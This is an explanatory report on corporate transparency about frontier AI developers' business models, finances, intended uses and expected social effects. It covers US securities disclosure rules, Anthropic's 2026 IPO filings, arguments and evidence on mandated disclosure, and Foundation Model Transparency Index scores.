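# Corporate transparency about the commercial plans and intended uses of frontier AI systems

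## What information is at issue, and who can demand it?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies develop these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They publish long documents about how they tested their models, but much less about how they expect to make money from the models, what they want people to use them for, and how they expect them to affect work and society. Corporate transparency here means how much people outside a company can learn about these matters, whether the company discloses them by choice or because the law requires it.

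A developer's commercial plan shapes what it builds, whom it sells to and which risks it accepts. The concern is that if only executives and a few financiers know the plan, workers, lawmakers and the public cannot prepare for its consequences or object in time to make a difference.

### Four kinds of information

A company's business model is who pays it, and for what. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took its first step toward selling shares to the public in June 2026, the advertising trade press wanted to know whether it would compete for advertisers' money. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said it would not, because the company was building software for businesses to work with, not an advertising network.

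Financial information covers revenue, costs and commitments to spend. Anthropic first disclosed its finances in full in an October 2026 filing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Franzen cautions needs unpacking.

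An intended use is what a developer says a system is for, as distinct from what the developer permits and what people do with the system. In the same filing, Franzen reports, Anthropic said it wants to move Claude beyond answering questions and writing code, toward millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks.

Expected effects on society are the consequences a company foresees for people who may never be its customers. Franzen also reports that Anthropic warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous agents, and that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. A developer's forecast of how many office jobs such agents will replace would also fall into this category.

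These kinds of information overlap in practice. A plan to sell AI systems that can work autonomously for weeks is a revenue plan, but it also implies a claim about employment. A company can still disclose one kind of information without the others. For example, a half-year revenue figure doesn't show how many jobs the company's customers plan to cut.

Safety documentation usually takes the form of a system card, in which a developer describes how it tested a new model, what dangerous abilities or faults it found, and what safeguards it added. A reader may learn from it how often the model gave harmful answers in tests, but not normally which industries the developer is counting on for revenue. Early proposals for standard reporting also focused more on the model than on the business. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed periodic, structured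 reports on the development and deployment of large AI models, and summarized the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act as covering training data, energy usage, model evaluations and risk management.

"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" models its proposal on the reports that social media companies publish, and it acknowledges their flaws. Platforms chose what to include, so they could report only flattering facts, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the numbers. Voluntary statements about business plans have the same two weaknesses.

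### Who has leverage

No outsider has a general right to see a private company's plans. What outsiders can learn depends on their bargaining power or on which laws they can invoke.

Investors can refuse to fund a company until they have examined its books, a process called due diligence. A large customer can set conditions before it signs a contract. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) adds insurers, who can raise premiums or exclude a risk from a policy, and independent auditors, who can check a company's statements without exposing its technology to everyone. The paper does not claim that such pressure is enough to protect society's interests, and one of its examples suggests why. AI vendors have kept up their sales by offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover the customer's losses. A customer with that promise has less reason to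 ask where the risk comes from. Investors and customers must also usually keep what they learn confidential.

Regulators can compel answers, but only within their mandates. The most important one here is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares. Its task is to protect investors, so its rules cover what investors need to know.

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and some of these become public as evidence. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) cites *Garcia v. Character.AI & Google*, in which the court in May 2025 let claims proceed over a teenager's suicide that a chatbot's messages had allegedly encouraged. This is a powerful tool, but it covers only documents that bear on the claim and is available only after somebody alleges harm.

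The general public has the least power to demand this information. Freedom-of-information law covers records that government agencies hold, not a company's own files. The public therefore depends on what companies choose to publish, what others force them to disclose, and what journalists obtain.

### What a public company must report

The biggest difference in US law is between public and private companies. A public company has registered its shares with the SEC, usually so that it can sell them to anyone, which gives it a continuing duty to report.

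Much of that duty is limited to material facts. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, according to the Court's wording as reproduced by Thomson Reuters. For uncertain events, a later case, *Basic v. Levinson*, weighs probability against magnitude. For example, if a company faces a one-in-twenty chance of a $10 billion court award, the expected cost is $500 million, and the risk may well be material even though the company will probably never have to pay.

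Companies report on three main forms:

- The 10-K is the annual report. It includes audited accounts, a description of the business and a list of risk factors, meaning the things that could go wrong for investors.
- The 10-Q is a shorter quarterly report.
- The 8-K is a notice of a significant event, which the company must generally file within four business days.

Some events, such as a bankruptcy, trigger an 8-K automatically, while others require one only if the company judges them material. Strauss and colleagues explain that cybersecurity incidents have had their own item on the form since 2023, and that companies must report them only if they judge them material. They found no equivalent item for AI incidents and proposed one.

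The test covers some of the four kinds of information better than others. It clearly covers revenue and costs, and most of the business model. Intended uses matter to investors when a large share of future sales depends on them. Effects on society count only when they affect the company through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. A developer that expected its products to put many people out of work, but expected no cost to itself, could reasonably conclude that it did not need to tell investors.

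These duties may soon be reduced. According to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), the SEC proposed in May 2026 to extend reduced disclosure to more companies and to give newly listed ones a five-year on-ramp. Another proposal would let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. That proposal was still pending in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticized it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

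### The prospectus and the confidential draft

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus. The prospectus is often the first full account of the business that outsiders can read, but it comes without an official guarantee. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

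The company can first submit a draft registration statement for nonpublic review, an option SEC staff have offered to companies of any size since 2017. Staff send comments on the draft, and the company revises it. The main condition, given in the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), is that the company must publicly file the statement and every draft it submitted at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to large investors.

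On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced in two short paragraphs that it had submitted a confidential draft filing for its offering (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement gave no financial figures, and the company had not yet set a price or number of shares. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, almost five months after SEC staff received the draft. The public then had 15 days, the legal minimum, to read the filing before the road show began on November 10 (Anthropic, 2026).

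The company must release its earlier drafts, so outsiders can eventually compare what it first wrote with what it wrote after the staff's comments. The comment letters come out no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, when investors have already bought the shares.

The draft's secrecy is also not guaranteed. The statute protects only drafts submitted by "emerging growth companies", a category for smaller newcomers, and Anthropic did not tick the box for that category on its form. Larger companies rely on SEC staff policy, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises them to request confidential treatment separately. SEC staff warn that a company's public statements about its offering may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft when someone files a freedom-of-information request.

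### How a very large company can stay private

A company that never sells shares to the public can go a long time without any continuing duty to disclose information to the public. It can raise unlimited sums under an exemption known as Regulation D if it sells almost entirely to accredited investors, which are institutions and individuals who meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. The rules against fraud still apply, so it may not lie to its investors.

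Once enough people hold a company's shares, it must register and report even if it doesn't want to. Until 2012 the threshold was 500 holders of record, and Strauss and colleagues describe Google and Facebook as companies that had to go public as they grew. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act of 2012, or JOBS Act, raised the threshold. Under the current test, set out in the SEC's 2016 rule *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*, a company must register within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year if, on the last day of that year, it had more than $10 million in total assets and a class of its shares had either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who were not accredited investors. The JOBS Act also let companies leave shares that employees received as pay out of the holder count.

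"Holder of record" means a name on the company's own list of shareholders. Under the eCFR's *Definition of securities "held of record"*, a regularly updated online copy of the SEC's counting rule, an organization on that list counts as one holder. Investors often pool their money in a special purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that exists only to own shares in one business, and a vehicle with 150 investors adds only one name to the list. Strauss and colleagues group this gap with the changes of 2012, but the JOBS Act greatly widened a gap that already existed. Under an SEC staff interpretation dated September 2008, which PwC reproduces, companies already did not have to look past the record owner to the people behind it.

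An invented company, Larkfield AI, shows the combined effect. It has billions of dollars in assets and the backers listed below. All the institutions and pooled vehicles among them are accredited.

| Backers | Number with a stake | Holders of record that count |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions investing directly | 350 | 350 |
| Accredited individuals investing directly | 600 | 600 |
| Early backers who are not accredited | 120 | 120 |
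| Investors in 40 pooled vehicles | 6,000 | 40 |
| Employees paid in stock | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 12,070 | 1,110 |

More than 12,000 people and institutions have money or pay that depends on Larkfield. Legally, it has 1,110 holders, 120 of them not accredited, so it is well under both limits and does not have to make public disclosures. Under the old limit of 500, it would have had to register even with employees left out of the count.

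The counting rule has a safeguard. If a company knows, or has reason to know, that investors are using a form of ownership primarily to get around the registration requirement, it must count the people behind it. Larkfield would then have 7,070 holders. But pooled vehicles also have ordinary uses, such as letting small investors into a deal with a high minimum, so it is hard to prove that investors are using one primarily to avoid registration.

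### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that might seem to promise more openness. Such a company is for-profit, but its directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, defines a public benefit broadly. The law firm Morris Nichols summarizes it as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders' financial ones. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

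The form leaves directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance does not for that reason act in bad faith or breach the duty of loyalty, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The form also adds little to what the public can demand. The company must give its stockholders a statement about the benefit at least every two years, but according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 366*, it has to publish that statement only if its charter or bylaws require it.

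## Why is the lack of disclosure seen as a governance problem?

A private developer can legally keep its plans from the public, and even a listed one must report little beyond what matters to investors. Critics give four reasons for treating this as a governance problem. Each would require somewhat different information to be disclosed, and each faces a serious objection. All four depend on someone acting differently once the information is public. Researchers have tested that assumption in other industries, with mixed results.

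### How a product earns money shapes how it behaves

*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that outsiders can't judge the risks of an AI product without knowing how it earns money. The reasoning is roughly that a company designs its product to increase whatever it gets paid for, and the product's risks depend on how it behaves once people use it. Ilan Strauss, an economist, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, run the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for standard reporting on AI.

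Some critics of the lack of disclosure cite social media as their main evidence. They say the platforms began by helping people connect, but the need to make money led them to trap users' attention. They quote OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, who has called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". They expect AI companions and endless generated video to follow the same path.

Suppose that Larkfield AI, the invented company in the table above, sells a chatbot. If advertisers pay for it, Larkfield earns more when conversations run longer. If users pay a flat monthly fee, a heavy user raises Larkfield's computing bill without adding revenue. If businesses pay for each finished task, Larkfield earns more by finishing more of them, perhaps with fewer pauses for human approval. All three plans could start from the same model, so pre-release tests might not reveal the difference.

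The comparison with social media has a weakness, though, because outsiders knew how the platforms made money. Facebook has reported its advertising revenue to investors since it went public in 2012, yet its feed still developed in the way that Strauss and O'Reilly deplore. Outsiders knew much less about what the company measured, what it rewarded its engineers for improving, and what it had learned about the effects on users. If the comparison holds, disclosing who pays would not be enough. The AI Disclosures Project aims to go further by studying the metrics companies use to manage their AI systems and basing disclosure standards on them.

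The AI Disclosures Project argues in its statement of purpose that a company competing for market share may correctly identify a risk and then spend too little on countering it, which a capability test would not reveal. This is a reason for commercial disclosure even for people who worry mainly about dangerous capabilities. They may object that a regulator will learn more from testing a model than from reading a pricing plan, since a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer sells subscriptions or advertising. Strauss and O'Reilly answer that AI is a "normal technology", a phrase they take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and that fears of runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings. Their claim is stronger than they need and harder to defend than the Project's.

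Testing and business disclosure cover different risks. Knowing the business model helps people judge risks that come from how a company designs a product, whom it sells to and how soon it releases the product. But the broader claim that nobody can judge any risk without knowing the business model goes too far.

### Effects that companies foresee and do not publish

Developers may foresee effects on work before anyone else, because they know what their unreleased models can do and which tasks customers want to hand over. If they don't share what they expect, governments, workers and schools will start preparing too late, because retraining programs, school courses and changes to unemployment insurance take years to set up.

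*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best historical support for this argument. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report from three senior academics and policy experts in September 2024. It describes two industries that knew more than they told the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack. In the energy industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and said its concentration could realistically rise 25 percent by 2000. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer had told its internal task force that climate change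 could halt world economic growth.

Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also leave the effects of AI on labor out of their report, so they don't extend the comparison from cancer and climate change to office jobs. They do ask for more openness about where in the economy people use AI models, which they consider necessary for projecting how AI will affect work.

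One objection is that such forecasts are too uncertain to be useful. The energy companies were modelling physics, and ExxonMobil's researchers did it well. The report puts the accuracy of their warming projections at 63 to 83 percent. A forecast of job losses also depends on wages, the law and how customers reorganize their work, and developers don't know any of these especially well. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate, since a forecast that their systems will replace many workers can help sell them. Publishing a bad forecast would do harm if it led students to abandon a profession.

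But a rough forecast can still be useful if every estimate in its range supports the same decision. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that unchecked climate change would cost 5 percent of GDP a year and possibly as much as 20 percent, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. It put the cost of reducing emissions at about 1 percent, so even the lowest estimate of the damage supported acting. By contrast, a forecast that AI will remove between 1 and 40 percent of accounting jobs would not help a college decide whether to close its accounting course.

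Developers could instead publish the facts behind their forecasts, such as the tasks customers pay for and the occupations their sales staff target. In the United States, requiring these facts would also be legally safer than requiring the forecasts. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", which a prediction of mass unemployment is not.

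### People who bear the costs have no right to the information

The law requires public companies to report material facts to investors. It gives no such protection to office workers whose jobs a company's product may replace, although they may have more to lose. Legal protection of access to information therefore depends on whether people might buy shares, regardless of whether the product might harm them. Critics have made a similar complaint about Anthropic's prospectus.

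Strauss and O'Reilly make part of this argument. They think a company that draws heavily on the public's savings should meet the public's disclosure standards, and they call Anthropic's public-benefit structure and OpenAI's former "capped-profit" structure accountability shields. But they would base disclosure on materiality, an investor's test, which would not help the office worker much. They point out that investor disclosures are public, so journalists, banks and courts can use them too. This helps the worker when investors happen to share the worker's concerns.

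Governments can require broader disclosure. The European Union, for example, requires many private companies to publish their accounts, partly to protect people other than shareholders. In the United States, more than 99.9 percent of firms are exempt from such requirements, according to the economics site VoxEU.

But rivals read disclosures too. Managers complain, VoxEU reports, that publishing profit margins, cost structures and research spending helps competitors decide where to invest. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) offers evidence for this concern. It used the thresholds in Europe's reporting rules to estimate the effect of requiring firms to publish financial statements. Fewer firms innovated, the average firm spent less on innovation, and smaller firms suffered most. Total innovation spending in an industry did not fall, which suggests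 that fewer firms were doing the same amount of innovation.

This is a good reason to exempt small AI companies from a new duty, but a weaker one for exempting frontier developers, which are very large. Frontier developers could still lose something if a rival learned their cost of serving a customer or which product they plan to sell next.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies publish what their competitors already know, which would do them little commercial harm, and give commercially sensitive facts to the government in confidence, as long as the government can keep them secure. Much of the material already exists inside the companies, so reporting it should not cost much. This largely answers the worry about trade secrets, but only officials would receive the most sensitive information, and the office worker would have to rely on them to act on it.

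### Private commitments can expose the wider economy

When an ordinary private company fails, its backers, staff and creditors take most of the loss. A frontier developer may have promised to buy so much computing power and electricity that its failure would also hurt its suppliers, the banks that lent to those suppliers, and pension savers who own the suppliers' shares. They all have an interest in knowing whether the developer can pay, but if it is private they have no right to see its accounts.

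Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in October 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, that the leading AI companies were influencing public markets from outside the disclosure system. By their account, AI-related investment contributed more to US growth than consumer spending did in the first half of 2025, although much of that investment relied on imported machinery. They said they didn't fully know how much borrowing and how many "opaque circular deals" supported this growth.

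In a circular deal, a supplier finances its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in Larkfield, and Larkfield spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales, even though no money has come in from outside the two companies. If Larkfield fails to find enough paying users, the chipmaker loses a large customer and the value of its stake at the same time. Its shareholders could have foreseen this only if they had known about the investment, the purchases and Larkfield's finances.

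Without the missing figures, outsiders can't measure the risk, so they can't conclude that it is large. They would need the accounts that the companies keep private, which is perhaps the best reason for someone outside the companies to see them.

Publishing the figures might also encourage a race. A developer that sees a rival's spending plans may feel it has to match them, and its shareholders may demand the same growth. It is hard to say how strong this effect would be, because developers already announce many of their largest deals, and full accounts could also make investors less enthusiastic by showing how much money a company is losing.

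Bommasani and colleagues hope that disclosure can produce a "race to the top", in which companies that publish independently checked safety measures compete to have better ones. That seems plausible for safety measures, but less so for revenue targets. If the aim is to protect the financial system, regulators could collect information about spending commitments and debts in confidence, which would give rivals less to react to. Small investors in a developer's suppliers would still have to trust regulators to monitor it.

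### Transparency is not the same as accountability

The California report supports more disclosure, but as a means to other ends. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency by itself does not guarantee accountability or redress. If an AI system harms someone, publishing information about it neither compensates that person nor prevents the next harm. They also discuss a concern some scholars call "transparency washing", in which people pursue openness without achieving substantive change. Their remedy is to make information public where possible, so that journalists, researchers and civil society can use it, and to plan in advance how to analyze it and base decisions on it.

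They also recommend independent checks, because developers understand only part of what their technology does and have an interest in how others see it. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law. Such protection could matter a good deal for business plans, because an employee who finds that the company has shelved its own forecast of job losses has probably not found anything illegal.

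Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more with little harm to security, competition or innovation, because the industry is still too immature for such trade-offs to matter much. They firmly believe this but did not measure it. They also call for more openness about how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their tests before release, and the effects of their models once in use, but they do not list revenue plans. Their report is therefore good support for publishing data on use and effects, but only indirect support for making companies publish their commercial strategy.

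### Does disclosure change conduct?

In 1964, the United States Congress did roughly what critics now want for AI developers when it extended existing disclosure rules to large companies they had not covered. The rules had required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish regular reports since 1934, but had not applied to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange.

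*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that the companies most affected by the new disclosure rules earned returns about 3.5 percent higher than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Investors evidently valued the rules. But share prices measure only what disclosure is worth to shareholders, so this result doesn't show whether workers or neighbors benefited.

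The best-known evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded by requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in their windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring the restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

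Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with confidential tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene had no visible effect on its revenue. Afterwards, an A grade brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B on average. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent, which suggested that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens and not just more generous inspectors.

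The hospital result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the original five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards arrived. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found nearly the same apparent effect.

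In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of the state. They conceded that the difference was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but an outbreak fading across the whole region seems a simpler explanation.

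Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue and gave no reason to doubt them, so there is still decent evidence that restaurants and their customers responded to the cards. But the evidence that fewer people fell ill, which was the point of the policy, is now weak. This matters beyond Los Angeles because officials or commentators had cited the hospital result in 61 percent of the debates Ho and colleagues identified over adopting restaurant grades.

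The broadest attack on disclosure rules is Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2010 working paper that a law review published in 2011. The two law professors found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three states and reviewed the research on whether such rules work. They found that people usually didn't read the information, didn't understand it or didn't use it. In one study, about one online shopper in a thousand opened the contract terms, and the median time spent on the page was 29 seconds. A software company once hid an offer of $1,000 in its license agreement, and nobody claimed it until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

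Critics of mandatory disclosure blame lawmakers and companies as well as lazy readers. They argue that lawmakers respond to each new scandal by requiring another disclosure, until there are too many for anyone to read. Companies may interpret the duty narrowly or resist it. Disclosure can also displace better regulation, because passing a disclosure law lets lawmakers avoid harder choices. This seems a real danger for AI, where requiring companies to publish expected job losses would be much cheaper for a government than a program to help the people who lose their jobs.

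Other scholars think this criticism of disclosure goes too far. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a reviewer of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book argues that they ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. They themselves allow that very simple information can help, and use the Los Angeles grades as their example. They mainly object to giving inexperienced people complicated facts and expecting them to decide wisely, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests. The likely readers of an AI developer's accounts, however, are analysts, journalists, unions and officials, many of whom read such documents for a living.

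### Which conditions for success hold for AI companies?

*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) compares eight major transparency policies and concludes that disclosure works only when both the people who use the information and the companies that provide it make it part of their everyday decisions. The Transparency Policy Project, which three of the same scholars directed at Harvard, describes this as a cycle in which users learn something and change their behavior, and companies then change theirs to avoid losing out to competitors.

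For AI developers, the cycle would work better with some readers than with others:

| Reader | What the reader could do | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Sell the shares or refuse to buy | Capital becomes more expensive |
| Business customer | Choose another supplier | Revenue falls |
| Regulator | Investigate or write a rule | Fines or new duties |
| Worker or union | Bargain with the employer that uses the AI | Little, unless the employer cancels its order |
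| School | Change its courses | None |

The conditions therefore hold best for investors and large customers, who already have the most leverage. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere, but an employee whose company adopts an AI system usually can't choose another one. Bommasani and colleagues note that once AI systems are widely used, individuals can't meaningfully opt out of their effects on society.

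*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analyses eighteen policies and adds further conditions. The information has to be accurate, and the rules have to keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes and, above all, focus on the needs of ordinary citizens. Public companies' accounts are fairly accurate because they are audited. Statements about intended uses or future jobs have no comparable check, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that listed companies' disclosures about AI amount to platitudes. The simplest way for a company to avoid the disclosure rules for listed companies is to stay private.

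A common format for disclosure would also help. In parts of Los Angeles County where restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grade cards, hygiene scores improved almost as much as where the law required display. This may be because customers know that every restaurant has a card and suspect any that hides it, although Jin and Leslie caution that owners may have expected display to become mandatory soon. AI developers have no agreed format for reporting intended uses or expected effects on employment, so a company that discloses nothing doesn't stand out in the same way.

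Even a single grade can mislead. Ho's earlier research on restaurant grading, summarized by the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York. A single score for a developer's effect on society would be even harder to get right, because people disagree about what it should measure.

The limited evidence from AI suggests that current transparency practices serve ordinary users least well. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. It found that 28 percent of users felt these practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers. The researchers recruited many participants through personal contacts, and asked about things like source citations and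 independent audits, not business plans. Still, if users are poorly served by information about a product they use, a long financial filing is unlikely to serve them better.

Disclosure may change companies' behavior more through legal consequences than through public pressure. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reviews environmental disclosure rules and finds that they often fail to change behavior. It finds the most promise in rules that work through legal mechanisms, and finds that persuasion and economic pressure did not drive change. If the same is true of AI, a developer's published plan would influence its conduct mainly where a regulator or court could hold the company to it.

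Helping people prepare is a more modest aim for disclosure than changing what developers do. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a response to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that a disclosure has to be judged by its purpose. A school that learns which tasks businesses are paying AI systems to do can revise its courses even if the developer changes nothing. For this to work, the information has to be early, specific and roughly right, and the school needs the money and staff to act on it.

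## How much do developers disclose when it is measured?

AI developers have no agreed format for disclosing their plans, but since 2023 researchers at Stanford and several other universities have graded them against a common checklist, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which companies build products. The third edition came out in December 2025 and was still the latest a year later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average score of 40.69 out of 100. The developers were especially secretive about how much people use their models, who those people are, and how this use affects the economy.

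### How the scoring works

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no test worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which helps run the index, publishes each company's scored checklist with the rules and a sample answer for every indicator. In CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the rule for the cost of building a model requires a figure to one significant digit and an explanation of how the company measured it. The sample answer is about $200 million, split among data, staff and computing. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed", so it scored zero.

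The researchers contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to fill in the checklist for their flagship model. The researchers filled it in themselves for six more developers they thought too important to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, for each company, the agent found material the humans had missed on 13 indicators and missed material they had found on eight. It also returned a lot of irrelevant material, so people had to check all its output.

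Two members of the team then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent and settled the other 138 by discussion. If they had awarded points at random, at about the same overall rate, they would have agreed roughly half the time, so the criteria seem fairly clear.

Finally, the companies saw their scores and could reply. The average score then rose by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Such large gains at a correction stage suggest that a score partly measures how much effort a company puts into the index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25.

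Effort doesn't explain the whole gap. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can meet only if it has already published something, such as a log of changes to the model. The companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, averaging 4.6 of the six points compared with 3.5 for the others.

### Who scored well

| Company | Score | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
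|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Researchers |
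| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Both | Researchers |

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both markets and 23 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

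The pattern is based on very few companies, though. Amazon scored about the same as Google, so the business-focused group's lead comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The group may also be unusually open, because secretive companies could decline to take part. One developer that declined told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers.

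A stock market listing seems to make little difference to a company's score. The five companies listed at the time (Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta) averaged 46 and the eight private ones averaged 37, but without IBM the listed companies' average falls to 34. This isn't very surprising, since securities law requires a company to report on its whole business and the index mostly covers a single model.

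Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on what a company chooses to do. IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, although nothing in the market forced either result. But IBM probably risked less by disclosing than a frontier developer would. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer, the only other company to disclose a cost, reported $7 million to $8 million. A competitor would learn much more from the same figure for a frontier model. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

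The five largest American developers in the index, apart from IBM and xAI, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues guess that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing scores can put pressure on the worst performers without much effect on companies in the middle.

### Plans and uses: a worked example

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with a developer's commercial plans. Fifteen do, at least in part:

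- Three concern how the company spends its resources: the cost of the model, the share of computing power that each team receives, and an organization chart with headcounts.
- One is a roadmap of future models and products.
- Three concern how much people use the model, for what, and where.
- Seven, which the index groups under "impact", ask for the developer's own main products that use the model, other companies' main products that use it, the number of monthly users, the split between consumers and businesses, the five biggest business customers, the five largest government contracts, and an assessment of the model's benefits.
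- The last is a list of permitted and forbidden uses.

The results for five of the best-known developers follow. The row for the impact indicators gives each company's combined score out of seven.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal compute allocation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organization chart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
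| Amount of usage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification of usage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geography of usage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Products, users, customers and benefits (seven indicators) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Permitted uses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Anthropic earned three of the five points for usage data. It missed the point for its data deletion policy, and almost certainly the one for the amount of usage. The second miss is an inference from Wan and colleagues' statement that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic leads the other four companies mainly because it publishes analyses of what people do with Claude.

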